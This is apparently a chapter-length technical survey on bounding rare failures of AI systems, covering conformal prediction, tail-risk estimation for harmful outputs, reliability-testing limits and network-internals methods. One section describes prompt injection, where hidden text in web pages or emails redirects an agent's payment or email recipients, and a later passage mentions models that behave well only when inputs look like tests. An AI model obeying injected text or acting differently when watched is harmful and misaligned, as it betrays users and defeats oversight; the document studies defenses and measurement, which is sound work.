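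In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked whether a method could meet the weaker goal of 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, without naming the groups. A crude way is to require 99.5 percent coverage overall. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5 percent of its members. This makes the intervals very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do meaningfully better.

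Naming the groups in advance makes the problem tractable. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start from the fact that coverage is right for every input exactly when the coverage errors average to zero under every possible weighting of the inputs. They then require this only for a chosen family of weightings, such as one for each group. The threshold becomes a sum of adjustments for the groups that an input belongs to, so the groups can overlap, as age groups and languages do. Coverage in each group is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most

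(number of groups) / ((n + 1) × the group's share of inputs).

With 20 groups and 10,000 calibration cases, a group that makes up 5 percent of inputs gets coverage between 90 and 94 percent. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes this approach as a partial way around the impossibility result. The approach protects only the groups that somebody thought of, which may not include the pair of drugs that an assistant always gets wrong.

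### Filtering the answers of language models

A language model writes free text, so it has no fixed list of answers to choose from. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split each answer into separate claims, score the model's confidence in each, and delete the claims that score below a calibrated threshold. An answer counts as correct if every remaining claim is true, and human annotators judged the calibration examples. Raising the threshold only deletes claims, so the loss can't increase as the threshold rises, as the method requires. The filter guaranteed correct answers with 80 to 90 percent probability while keeping most of the original text.

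Those levels are harder to reach than they may sound, because an answer counts as correct only if every claim in it is true. If an answer has 20 claims and each has an independent 99 percent chance of being true, all 20 are true only 82 percent of the time. One loophole is that an empty answer counts as correct, because it contains no false claims.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*, addressed two weaknesses of the filter. Its reliability could vary with the topic, so they applied the group method. It also deleted many true claims, so they trained better confidence scores and weakened the guarantee for answers that would otherwise lose too much text. They tested these methods on biographies and medical questions.

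*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) returns a set of whole answers instead. It first uses the Clopper-Pearson bound to choose how many answers to sample, so that the chance that none is correct is at most α. If no number within the sampling limit is enough, it abstains. Otherwise, it removes answers in which the model has little confidence, using conformal risk control with a second limit β. A set counts as correct if at least one of its answers is close enough to a reference answer by an automatic measure, even if the others are wrong.

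On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, with both limits set to 5 percent, the combined limit was 9.75 percent, and five small open models had average error rates between 7.7 and 8.9 percent. Wang and colleagues state that the combined limit holds with confidence 1 − δ. This claim looks too strong, because conformal risk control limits only an average over calibration sets, so the δ should apply only to the first step.

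### Limits for each part of an agent's action

Groups matter even more when a model can act. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured commands with several fields, such as the account and amount of a payment or the recipient and body of an email. An attacker can redirect a payment by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that a limit on the average risk across fields is the wrong kind of limit here, because outside text may legitimately influence the body of an email but should never determine the recipient.

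They count a failure when the controller lets through a "violated" field, meaning one that untrusted text changed against the user's intent. In their experiments, they counted a field as violated if it followed the goal that the benchmark had injected, with no human judgment involved.

Targets, the fields that determine where an action goes, made up about 12 percent of all fields. A 1 percent limit on failures across all fields could therefore allow failures in about 8 percent of targets. In practice, failures were sometimes even more concentrated in targets. On the benchmark InjecAgent, a controller with a 10 percent overall limit failed on only 2.9 percent of all fields, but it let through every attacked target.

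Rahman and colleagues instead give each role its own threshold and its own limit, which amounts to conformal risk control within groups. With a 1 percent limit, target failures were between 0.0 and 0.3 percent across six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a comparison using a 2 percent limit and a detector that a real service could use, attacks succeeded in 39.7 percent of attacked runs without a defense and in none with the role limits. But the share of tasks completed fell from 35.1 to 9.9 percent when the controller blocked suspicious calls, or to 25.2 percent when it restored trusted values. The controller also interfered with 30.6 percent of harmless fields. These figures all come from recorded runs, so they do not show how an agent would replan after a block.

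As with the routing model, a poor score makes the system less useful. One detector became nearly useless when the attacker's text no longer appeared word for word in what the agent read. Recalibration still kept target failures at 0.04 percent, but only by interfering with 84 percent of harmless fields.

Rare roles, like any small group, have too little data to certify a low limit. The smallest limit the method can certify for a role is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration fields with that role. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, so Rahman and colleagues had to pool them with targets and commands. The resulting certificate covers the pool as a whole, not credentials separately. Certifying a 1 percent limit for credentials alone with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 fields. There were only 91 across all six models, enough for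 a limit of about 3 percent.

The limits also depend on how common attacks are, because the failure rate is a share of all target fields, including harmless ones. In these tests, between 85 and 94 percent of the target fields were under attack. If only 1 percent were, as might happen in ordinary use, a controller could let every attack through and still meet a 1 percent limit. Rahman and colleagues propose calibrating on attacked fields alone, which bounds the share of attacks that succeed.

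## Does the probability lie in the system's own randomness or in its inputs?

The tester draws inputs at random, and many systems also make random choices of their own, as a language model does when it samples each word. A guarantee's failure probability, such as 0.1 percent, combines both sources of randomness, although they require different precautions.

### Two systems with the same failure rate

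Suppose that system A fails on 0.1 percent of its runs, independently each time, whatever the input. System B makes no random choices and always fails on a particular 0.1 percent of inputs, never on the rest. If a tester gives each system 3,000 random inputs, once each, the number of failures follows the same distribution for both, so the tester can't tell them apart this way.

Now suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and the developer runs the system three times on each and takes the majority answer. A's majority is wrong only if at least two runs fail, which has a probability of

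3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or 3 in a million. B gives the same answer three times, so its failure rate stays at 0.1 percent. Someone who can choose the input can also make B fail every time, by finding one bad question and repeating it. No choice of input raises A's failure rate.

Retries hurt A instead when a user wants a harmful answer. The user can repeat the same question until A fails, which takes 1,000 attempts on average and has a 63 percent chance of happening within 1,000. On 99.9 percent of questions, B would never give a harmful answer, no matter how many times the user asked.

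Two formulas separate these cases. For a fixed prompt x, the failure probability is

p(x) = Pr[h(x, Y) = 1],

where Y is the system's random answer and h is the harm judge's verdict, with 1 for a failure. The overall failure probability is the average of p(x) over prompts from the reference distribution D:

p = E[p(x)], with x drawn from D.

The probability of failure on prompt x, p(x), is 0.1 percent on every prompt for A, while for B it is 1 on a few prompts and 0 on the rest. After k independent attempts at the same prompt, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p(x))ᵏ. A majority vote of three attempts fails with probability 3p(x)² − 2p(x)³, which is smaller than p(x) only when p(x) is below one half, so voting can make a system worse on prompts it usually gets wrong.

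A tester can distinguish A from B by repeating the prompts that failed, since A will almost certainly pass the second time. But repeated answers and rewordings of the same question don't count as new cases in a bound on p. If the tester runs each of 100 prompts 30 times, B has a 90 percent chance of passing all 3,000 runs.

Developers can partly control whether the randomness comes from the system or from its inputs. Setting a language model's temperature to zero makes it always pick the most probable next token, which in principle makes its answers repeatable. If a prompt then fails once, it will fail for every user, and retrying it won't help.

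### Random algorithms and random inputs

In 1977 the computer scientist Andrew Yao proved a classical link between the two kinds of chance, now called Yao's minimax principle. For a finite set of procedures and a finite set of inputs,

max over D of min over a of E[cost(a, x)] = min over R of max over x of E[cost(a, x)].

On the left, an opponent picks the hardest distribution D of inputs x, and the designer replies with the best fixed procedure a. On the right, the designer picks a random mixture R of procedures, and the opponent replies with the worst single input. Both sides can measure either running time or the chance of an error.

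Suppose, for example, that a key lies in one of ten drawers and a program may open only one. If the key is equally likely to be in any drawer, every fixed choice fails 90 percent of the time. By Yao's principle, no randomized program can fail less than 90 percent of the time on its worst input. A program that opens a drawer at random fails exactly 90 percent of the time, wherever the key is. A program that always opens the first drawer does equally well on average, but it always fails if someone moves the key to the second.

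The principle is less useful for a model that already exists. It compares the best possible procedures on the hardest possible distribution, so a low failure rate on ordinary users' questions doesn't show how the model performs on its worst question. Randomness protects the designer only if the opponent chooses the input before seeing the random choices. An opponent who can predict the random number generator effectively faces a fixed procedure.

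Randomized smoothing uses added noise to get a guarantee for each input. It suits classifiers of images and other numerical data. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, runs the original classifier on many noisy copies, and returns the most frequent label. Suppose this label has a probability π of more than one half under the noise. An attacker who changes the input moves the center of the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the change is small. A change of length r can lower the label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − r/σ) at worst, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label therefore keeps its majority whenever

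r < σ·Φ⁻¹(π).

The binomial bound for clean trials gives a lower bound on π. If 3,000 noisy copies all get the same label, π is at least 99.9 percent with 95 percent confidence, and the safe radius is about 3.1σ. For σ = 0.25 and a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.77. An attacker could then change a single value by up to 0.77 without changing the label, but could change each value by only 0.002 if altering all 150,528 equally.

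This guarantee needs no distribution over images because all the randomness comes from the noise. It covers only small changes, and it shows that the label is stable but not that it is correct. Text is harder because one cannot add Gaussian noise to a word. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) cites work that instead perturbs a language model's tokens or its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model.

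### From average success to success on every input

Random self-reduction turns a program that always fails on certain inputs into one whose failures depend on its own random choices. It works for some mathematical problems, such as the discrete logarithm, where the task is to find the exponent k for which gᵏ equals a given number x in arithmetic modulo a prime. The user picks a random exponent b, runs the program on x·gᵇ instead of x, and subtracts b from the result.

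For example, with g = 2 and arithmetic modulo 11, the program might always fail on 7. If b is 1, the new question is 7 × 2 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11. The program finds that 2⁸ is 3, so 2⁷ must be 7. Whatever x was, the new question is equally likely to be any of the possible values, so the program succeeds on every x at its average rate. Exponents are easy to check, so the user can keep trying new values of b until an answer is right. A program that solved only 1 percent of cases would need about 100 attempts on average for any given case.

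Medical questions lack this structure. There is no rule for computing the right answer to one question from the right answer to an unrelated one, and rewordings of a question are far from a random sample of all questions.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that exposes a model's failures instead of preventing them. The model gives an answer and must then convince a verifier, an efficient program that a person has written and proved sound. For every input and every wrong answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, however capable or deceptive the model is. A model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least β over inputs from the reference distribution. Its answers are then correct with probability at least β − s over the same distribution.

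For example, a model can claim that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 and give the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 84 as proof. The verifier checks the equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger, and s is zero in this case.

The guarantee is thus average-case in β and worst-case in s. A user whose question comes from an unfamiliar distribution may never get an accepted answer, but will rarely have a wrong one accepted. Retries also matter if s is above zero, because regenerating the answer until the verifier accepts gives a wrong answer a new chance each time. After k attempts, the risk can be as high as k·s.

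Amit and colleagues propose two training methods, one of which rewards a model whenever the verifier accepts. They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of this method. But a model that learns from a verifier and then runs without one has only an average-case guarantee.

Interactive proofs cover a wide range of precisely defined problems, including every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Open-ended behavior usually falls outside that range because it has no definition of a correct answer. Amit and colleagues extend their theory to approximate answers and to questions with several right answers, but somebody still has to choose a numerical loss in advance and write a verifier for it. Wadhwa and colleagues note that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. A person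 can take the verifier's place, as in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), but if that person makes mistakes, soundness no longer holds for every answer.

### How often fixed prompts fail

Without such proofs, testers have to measure p(x) directly. For each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's most probable answer with 10,000 random samples at a temperature of 1. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

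| Model | Single most probable answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are small open models, and far larger ones may behave differently. The harm judge was also a language model, and its errors accumulate over many samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests, even if every answer were harmless. The result for Olmo suggests that false alarms were rarer than this, at least on Olmo's answers, but I still expect some of the 74 percent to be noise.

 

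Ten thousand samples per prompt are expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. If T(y|x) is the original model's probability of answer y and S(y|x) is the altered model's, the estimate from k answers is

p̂(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ [T(yᵢ|x) / S(yᵢ|x)] · h(x, yᵢ).

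The ratio in brackets is the importance weight. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs and the altered one gives it once in 10. Each harmful answer then has a weight of about 0.001. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the tester would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful answer.

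The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They are right on average, provided the altered model can produce every answer that the original can, but they have no guaranteed margin of error. If the original model occasionally gives a kind of harmful answer that the altered one almost never gives, most runs will miss it and their estimates will be too low. Comparison with ordinary sampling is also little help in checking estimates far below 1 in 10,000, and some are as low as 5 in a trillion.

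Real models lie between A and B. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. Rewording often changed p(x) by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent under the worst of the 25 wordings. A low p(x) for one wording is therefore weak evidence that p(x) will be low when the next user words the same request differently.

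### Bounds that hold with certainty

A language model's own probabilities allow a stricter bound. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so anyone with access to them can compute exactly how likely a given harmful answer is without sampling it. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful answers to a fixed prompt and add up their probabilities. The sum can never exceed p(x), so it is a lower bound that has no failure probability δ.

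In one experiment, ordinary sampling and the search each had a budget of 1,000 tokens. Sampling found no harmful answers, which gave a 95 percent interval for p(x) of 0 to 4.9 percent. The search proved that p(x) was at least 6 in 10 million. For another prompt, the lower bound was about 4 × 10⁻³⁴, which proves that a harmful answer is possible but is too small to be a reason to expect one. A lower bound can never show that a prompt is safe, and the judge in these experiments only looked for listed words.

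BEAVER, the program that Wadhwa and colleagues built, also computes an upper bound. It starts with all the probability unresolved. At each step it takes the most probable unresolved text. If the text is a complete answer, BEAVER applies the judge; otherwise, it extends the text with every possible next token. If the harmful answers found so far have a total probability of 12 percent and the harmless ones 70 percent, then p(x) must lie between 12 and 30 percent. If the program stops early, the interval is wider but still correct.

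Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and called a prompt risky if p(x) was above 10 percent. On toxic language, BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as a sampling method did, with less than a quarter of the computation. However, the sampling method also had to reach certainty, which it did by adding up the probabilities of the distinct answers it drew. A tester who accepts 95 percent confidence needs far fewer samples. If 60 percent of the answers to a prompt are toxic, ten samples are usually enough to show that the rate is above 10 percent.

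Bounds that hold with certainty are also limited in scope. The answers in these tests were at most 32 tokens long, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. On toxic language, the average gap between the two bounds was still 21 to 39 percentage points, far too wide to certify a limit such as 0.1 percent. The bounds apply only at a temperature of 1.

### From one prompt to many

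Bounds on p(x) become more useful when a tester combines them with a random sample of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts per task from a distribution of requests paired with adversarial instructions, counted the ones that BEAVER certified as risky, and applied the Clopper-Pearson formula to the count. In a privacy test, a prompt was risky if it made the model reveal an email address from a leaked collection more than 10 percent of the time. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of prompts in the distribution were risky for each of the five models.

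This statement has separate numbers for the two kinds of chance, 42 percent for the prompts and 10 percent for the model's own randomness. It would distinguish A from B, since p(x) is above 10 percent for none of A's prompts and for 0.1 percent of B's.

Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many times a user can sample answers to a prompt before the first unsafe one. For a fixed prompt, this number T follows a geometric distribution:

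Pr[T > t] = (1 − p(x))ᵗ.

Its average is 1/p(x). With system A, a user has a 90 percent chance of getting at least 105 safe answers first.

Davidov and colleagues train a model to predict a lower bound on T from the prompt alone, then calibrate it with a version of conformal prediction. Many prompts yield no unsafe answer within the sampling budget, so their T remains unknown. Davidov and colleagues handle this with methods that medical researchers use when patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They also choose which prompts to sample heavily, which makes the calibration more stable.

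They tested the method by having the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 complete sentences from a collection of 99,442. The bound was meant to hold for 90 percent of new prompts, and the measured rate was close to that. The formal guarantee is somewhat weaker, at roughly 86 percent of new prompts with 95 percent confidence, given about 19,900 calibration prompts.

Once calibrated, the predictor needs no further sampling, so a service could use it to decide which prompts need closer checking. But its guarantee is marginal, so it does not hold separately for the prompts with the highest predicted bounds, which a service would be most likely to leave unchecked. The guarantee also requires i.i.d. prompts, a condition that fails when users search for inputs that break the system.

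## How rare a failure can testing rule out?

By the rule of three, ruling out a failure probability of ε with 95 percent confidence takes about 3/ε clean trials:

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time to review them at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 25 working years |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 25,000 working years |

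A single failure raises the middle row to 4.7 million trials.

An automated harm judge makes it practical to run a few million trials. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will raise about 300 false alarms in 3 million trials, few enough for people to check. The harmful answers it misses are harder to catch, because nobody rereads the answers it passes.

A popular service collects trials much faster than any test does. A chatbot that answers 40 million health questions a day gets through 3 million in under two hours and 3 billion in 75 days. But any failures affect real patients, and somebody still has to judge the answers.

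### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers ran into this limit long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs such as flight controls, where the target can be one failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and showing with 95 percent confidence that a program meets the target takes three times as long, with no failures. Even 10,000 copies running in parallel would need 34 years.

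Butler and Finelli argued that having separate teams write several versions of a program does not reduce the testing needed to rule out very rare failures. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs, independently of each other, they fail together only once in 10 billion runs. But nobody can confirm that independence without observing joint failures, which takes as much testing as before. Experiments had also shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

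Kalra and Paddock (2016), at RAND, did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than this, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' fatality rate to within 20 percent, if it were close to that of human drivers, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

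### How much testing can prior evidence save?

These figures assume that the tester knows nothing about the system beforehand. A Bayesian can object that engineers already know a good deal from the design, simulations and earlier versions, and that this knowledge should count as evidence alongside the tests.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined the objection in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

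t₀ / (t₀ + t).

So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for 1,000 more, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of running for a million more. A more optimistic prior gives a more favorable estimate, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the prior, not the test. To expect a million hours after a clean test of 1,000, an assessor must have expected roughly a million before the test.

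Prior evidence is more useful when it suggests that the system has no faults at all, as a mathematical proof of correctness might. Let θ be the prior probability that the system never fails. The most cautious way to spread the remaining belief is to put all of it just above the limit ε, where a clean test has the least chance of exposing a bad system. After n clean trials, the probability that the system exceeds the limit is then

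(1 − θ)(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)ⁿ].

With ε at one in a million, an assessor with a θ of 90 percent needs about 750,000 clean trials to bring this probability down to 5 percent. With a θ of 50 percent, the number is 2.9 million, almost as many as the ordinary test requires. With a θ of 10 percent, it is 5.1 million, which is more than the ordinary test requires. The prior substantially reduces the number of trials only for an assessor who was nearly convinced already, and it is hard to see what could justify a θ of 90 percent for a language model. A good record from the previous version is weak support, because retraining produces a different model.

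A test with no failures gives a valid upper bound on the failure rate if the usual conditions on sampling and judging hold. The Bayesian version also gives a bound, for anyone who accepts the prior. Researchers have tried to reach failure rates lower than testing can rule out by extrapolating from near-failures, splitting a rare event into more likely ones, and analyzing the network's internals. These three methods give estimates instead of bounds because each depends on an assumption that the available data cannot confirm.

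### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A prompt that has produced only harmless answers can still have some probability of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the prompt's elicitation probability, p(x), and forecast how high the largest p(x) will be when the model receives many more prompts.

They first convert each p(x) into a score,

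ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)),

which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. If S(ψ) is the fraction of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

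where a is negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, the line is equivalent to a power law,

−ln Q(n) = C·n^(−c),

where C and c are constants that follow from a and b.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a p(x) above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p(x) above 1 in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the threshold has gone from −6 to −4, so its magnitude has shrunk by a third for a tenfold increase in prompts. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, one prompt in 10,000 will have a p(x) above 0.2 percent, and one in 100,000 will have a p(x) above 1.7 percent.

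Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, and made each forecast from 100 to 1,000 prompts. In most of these experiments, a failure was one specific harmful text or a keyword in it, because software can compute the probability of such a text directly. The comparison method fits a log-normal curve to all the prompts instead of a line to the worst ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

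| Forecast | Prompts in simulated deployment | Error, ten worst prompts | Error, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest p(x) | 10,000–90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with p(x) above a threshold | n/a | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, forecast from 1,000 prompts | 10,000–500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72 percent of the forecasts of the largest p(x) were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction.

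A smaller, more realistic experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error in forecasting the largest p(x) fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75 percent of the forecasts were right about whether that value would exceed one half.

These experiments extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. The method assumes that the deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the ten worst test prompts show the shape of the tail. The second assumption can fail without warning. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains an odd phrase that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99 percent chance of missing it, and the other prompts' scores would contain no sign of it. Jones and colleagues attach no margin of error to their forecasts. After a test that found no such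 prompts, a valid 95 percent upper bound on their share would still be about 3 in 1,000.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

Subset simulation, a method that structural engineers use to estimate how often buildings fail, reaches a rare event through a series of milder ones. Let F be the failure, and let F₁, F₂ and so on be events of increasing severity, each containing the next and the last being F itself. Then

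P(F) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F | Fₘ₋₁).

If each of nine factors is one tenth, their product is one in a billion, and a tester can estimate each factor from a modest sample.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this to language models with a program called RARETRAP. It needs a severity score for each answer, such as its length, and proceeds as follows:

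1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and score the model's answers.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the threshold for F₁.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts, accepting only those whose answers still pass the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again. The acceptance rule also keeps the prompts in proportion to their original probabilities.
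4. Repeat until the next threshold would reach the target score, then count how many of the current 1,000 prompts reach it.

After m − 1 intermediate thresholds, the estimate is 0.1^(m−1) times the fraction of the last set of answers that fail. For example, RARETRAP estimated how often the model Qwen3-14B falls into near-total repetition, defined as a score of at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The three intermediate thresholds were 0.38, 0.57 and 0.65, and about 41 percent of the last set reached 0.99. The estimate is 0.1³ × 0.41, or about 0.04 percent, and it used 3,700 answers. In 3,700 ordinary samples, a tester would expect only one or two such failures.

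Eshra and colleagues also measured how often models produce at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short prompt, which wastes computing power. These are some of the results for one common distribution of prompts:

| Model | Estimated probability | Answers used |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 2,800 |
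| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.03% | 3,700 |

The row with 200 answers comes from plain sampling, because the program skips the splitting when at least a tenth of its first 200 prompts fail. It skipped the splitting in 16 of the 40 evaluations of open-weight models.

RARETRAP's prompt distribution is artificial. It draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens using the embeddings of a small surrogate model. The resulting prompts have little in common with what users type, and Claude's provider blocked 73 percent of them. The estimates also depend heavily on the surrogate. For Qwen3.8-27B, switching from one small surrogate to another changed the estimated probability of near-total repetition from 5 percent to 0.09 percent. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as failure rates in use.

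In principle, RARETRAP could estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion event from only about 8,200 answers. But the lowest estimates in the study are about 1 in 2,400 for the open models and 1 in 4,300 for the commercial ones, which ordinary testing could reach with tens of thousands of samples. In four cases where Eshra and colleagues compared the two methods, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95 percent interval from ordinary sampling. They do not claim that RARETRAP is accurate for much rarer events.

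Splitting also assumes that milder events lead toward the failure and that small changes to a prompt can reach every region where it occurs. This is plausible for length and repetition. It would not hold for a model that fails only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, because no prompt would score as a near miss. Every run might then give the same estimate, which would be too low.

### Estimating the probability from the network's internals

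Both of those methods observe the model's behavior. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, wants to calculate the probability of a failure from the network itself, without having to find an input that causes one. If this worked, it might expose even a model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test.

Analyzing a network could greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. The center's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of the catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸, and estimating the three probabilities separately takes millions of samples instead of 10¹⁸. But if the conditions always occur together,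 the probability of the catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the center's 2024 proposal, describes a simple version. Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. The method starts with a Gaussian distribution over inputs, computes the mean and covariance of the activations after the first layer, and replaces their true distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. It repeats this for each later layer. The last layers are a catastrophe detector, so the final distribution gives the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

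Each replacement can distort the tails. ReLU, a common operation in networks, changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If its input is a standard Gaussian, its output exceeds 4 about once in 30,000 times. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the output exceeds 4 only about once in 3 billion times. The error is usually smaller in a wide network, because each activation sums many such outputs and the sum is closer to Gaussian.

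Hidden dependence can remain a problem even in a wide network, as a counterexample from the center shows. Let h be a function that looks random and outputs 1 for half of all inputs. The first layer computes h(x) and passes it on along with x. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values match. They always match, so the true probability of a 1 is 100 percent. But when h is complicated, the method cannot detect that the two values are the same, so it treats them as independent coin flips and estimates 50 percent. If a catastrophe required 20 such matches, each using a different function, it would always happen, but the method would estimate its probability at about one in a million.

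The center therefore considers layer-by-layer modeling fundamentally flawed and wants to model all the layers together. It also accepts that no efficient method is likely to be accurate for every network, and aims for estimates good enough to detect when a model would deliberately cause harm.

### How well do these estimates work?

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran the first experiments of this kind on language models. They used small models with one, two or four layers and drew every token of the input independently. The rare event was that one particular token became the model's top choice for the next word. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion samples and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could then run the model only about 65,000 times. (At one in a billion,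 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences, so the "true" values of the rarest tokens are themselves rough.)

The paper's best method based on model internals records the final activations for many inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the parts were independent. This turns 65,000 real samples into about 4 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the fraction of synthetic samples that produce the rare token. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling over inputs, which has to find inputs that produce the token.

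Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue methods that use a model's internals, because searching for an input that causes a failure sometimes cannot succeed. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the activations instead of the prompts. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method was more accurate than recombining parts on the same task for the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as accurate for the two-layer model. Recombining tended to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates counted much more, as they might in a safety audit. Splitting is unbiased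 under ideal conditions, but in this case only with respect to the distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to the activations, which may differ from the real one in the tail.

The center has since improved on the Gaussian method. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track means and covariances as well as higher-order cumulants, which describe how a distribution departs from a Gaussian. They study simple networks with random weights and prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor that grows with the network's width.

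They also tested the method on rare events, in networks 256 units wide. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities around 2 in a million with a relative error below 30 percent. Those probabilities are 100 times too low for that many samples to detect. The method continued to beat the alternatives until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times too low for the samples to detect.

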